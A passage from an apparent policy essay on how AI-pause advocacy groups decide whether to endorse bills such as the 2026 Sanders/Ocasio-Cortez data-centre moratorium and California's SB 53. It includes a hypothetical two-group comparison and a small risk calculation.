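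Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to join the two causes in the bill they announced on 25 March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". According to the text in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the bill's findings include quotations from FLI's 2023 letter and its superintelligence statement. The drafters did not need FLI's agreement to quote it, so the quotations are not evidence that FLI endorsed the bill.

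The House version of the data centre moratorium bill, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, would ban companies from building or expanding data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* lists some of the laws Congress would have to pass to end the moratorium. They would require government review of AI products before release, but also prevent job losses, protect households from higher electricity prices and let communities veto data centres.

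Under the moratorium, companies could go on training models in their existing data centres. Construction could resume once Congress had passed the listed laws, even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system. The moratorium would therefore use a construction ban to get intermediate measures, whereas many supporters of such measures hope they will lead to a halt.

ControlAI has publicly rejected a ban on new American data centres. Leahy and Alfour explain its position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, writing that a ban "does not directly address the risks from AI" and still leaves dangerous systems possible. They also reject deregulation and want governments to prohibit superintelligence. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay by a supporter of a treaty, adds that the bill could damage the movement for a treaty. Most people associate data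 centres with other complaints, and the essayist would rather have American laboratories build powerful AI than see the work move to less accountable countries.

PauseAI's position is harder to infer. Da Rui and Fournes write that it asks for a treaty and "never a unilateral pause", although its 2025 proposal told individual countries to act immediately. A chapter that wanted to back a national moratorium would have to argue that this added to PauseAI's positions rather than contradicting them. A founding director of PauseAI Australia says that when people bring up data centres, the chapter sticks to the facts and returns the conversation to extinction. No known document shows PauseAI, PauseAI US, MIRI or FLI endorsing the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

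### Five questions about a bill

Judging by their statements and choices, the groups seem to ask roughly the following five questions. No group has published this list as its policy, and no group necessarily asks all five.

- **Does it restrict anything dangerous?** Leahy and Alfour reject data-centre bans partly because companies could still build dangerous AI.
- **Does it block stronger laws?** PauseAI US had its supporters call Congress to oppose preemption.
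- **Can officials or legislators tighten it?** MIRI wants governments to build an off-switch that they could use later.
- **Do its supporters claim that it is enough?** PauseAI praised the EU AI Act but said the EU "must go further".
- **Does it take effort from something better?** ControlAI counts staff time spent promoting concern about job losses as a failure.

Groups can agree on the facts of a bill and still disagree about whether to endorse it. Suppose two groups that both want a halt are considering SB 53, California's disclosure law. Group A expects superintelligence in ten years and thinks smaller accidents will come first. Group B expects it in three years, with no useful warning.

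| Question | The facts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict anything dangerous? | Developers must follow their own safety frameworks but can keep training | Enforceable promises are a start | The dangerous work continues |
| Does it block stronger laws? | It bars local rules on frontier models, but the state can pass stricter ones | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Can it be tightened? | Legislators have to pass another bill | There is time for several | There may not be time for one |
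| Do supporters claim it is enough? | Governor Newsom said it balances protecting the public with letting the industry grow | The group can say when it signs that more is needed | Voters will hear only that California has regulated AI |
| Does it take effort from something better? | Signing is quick, but campaigning could take months | Sign, and leave the campaign to others | Even a signature blurs the demand for a halt |

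Group A endorses the bill and Group B declines. Only their forecasts and their guesses about how voters and legislators will react divide them.

In the earlier break-even example, suppose both groups think SB 53 would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9% if there is no halt. Group A believes the law would raise the chance of a halt from 10% to 11%, which would lower the overall risk from 18.5% to about 18.3%. Group B believes the law would lower the chance of a halt to 9%, which would raise the overall risk to just under 18.6%. Group B therefore has a reason not to endorse the bill, but the harm it expects is so small that its staff could probably do more good by working on a treaty than by fighting the bill.
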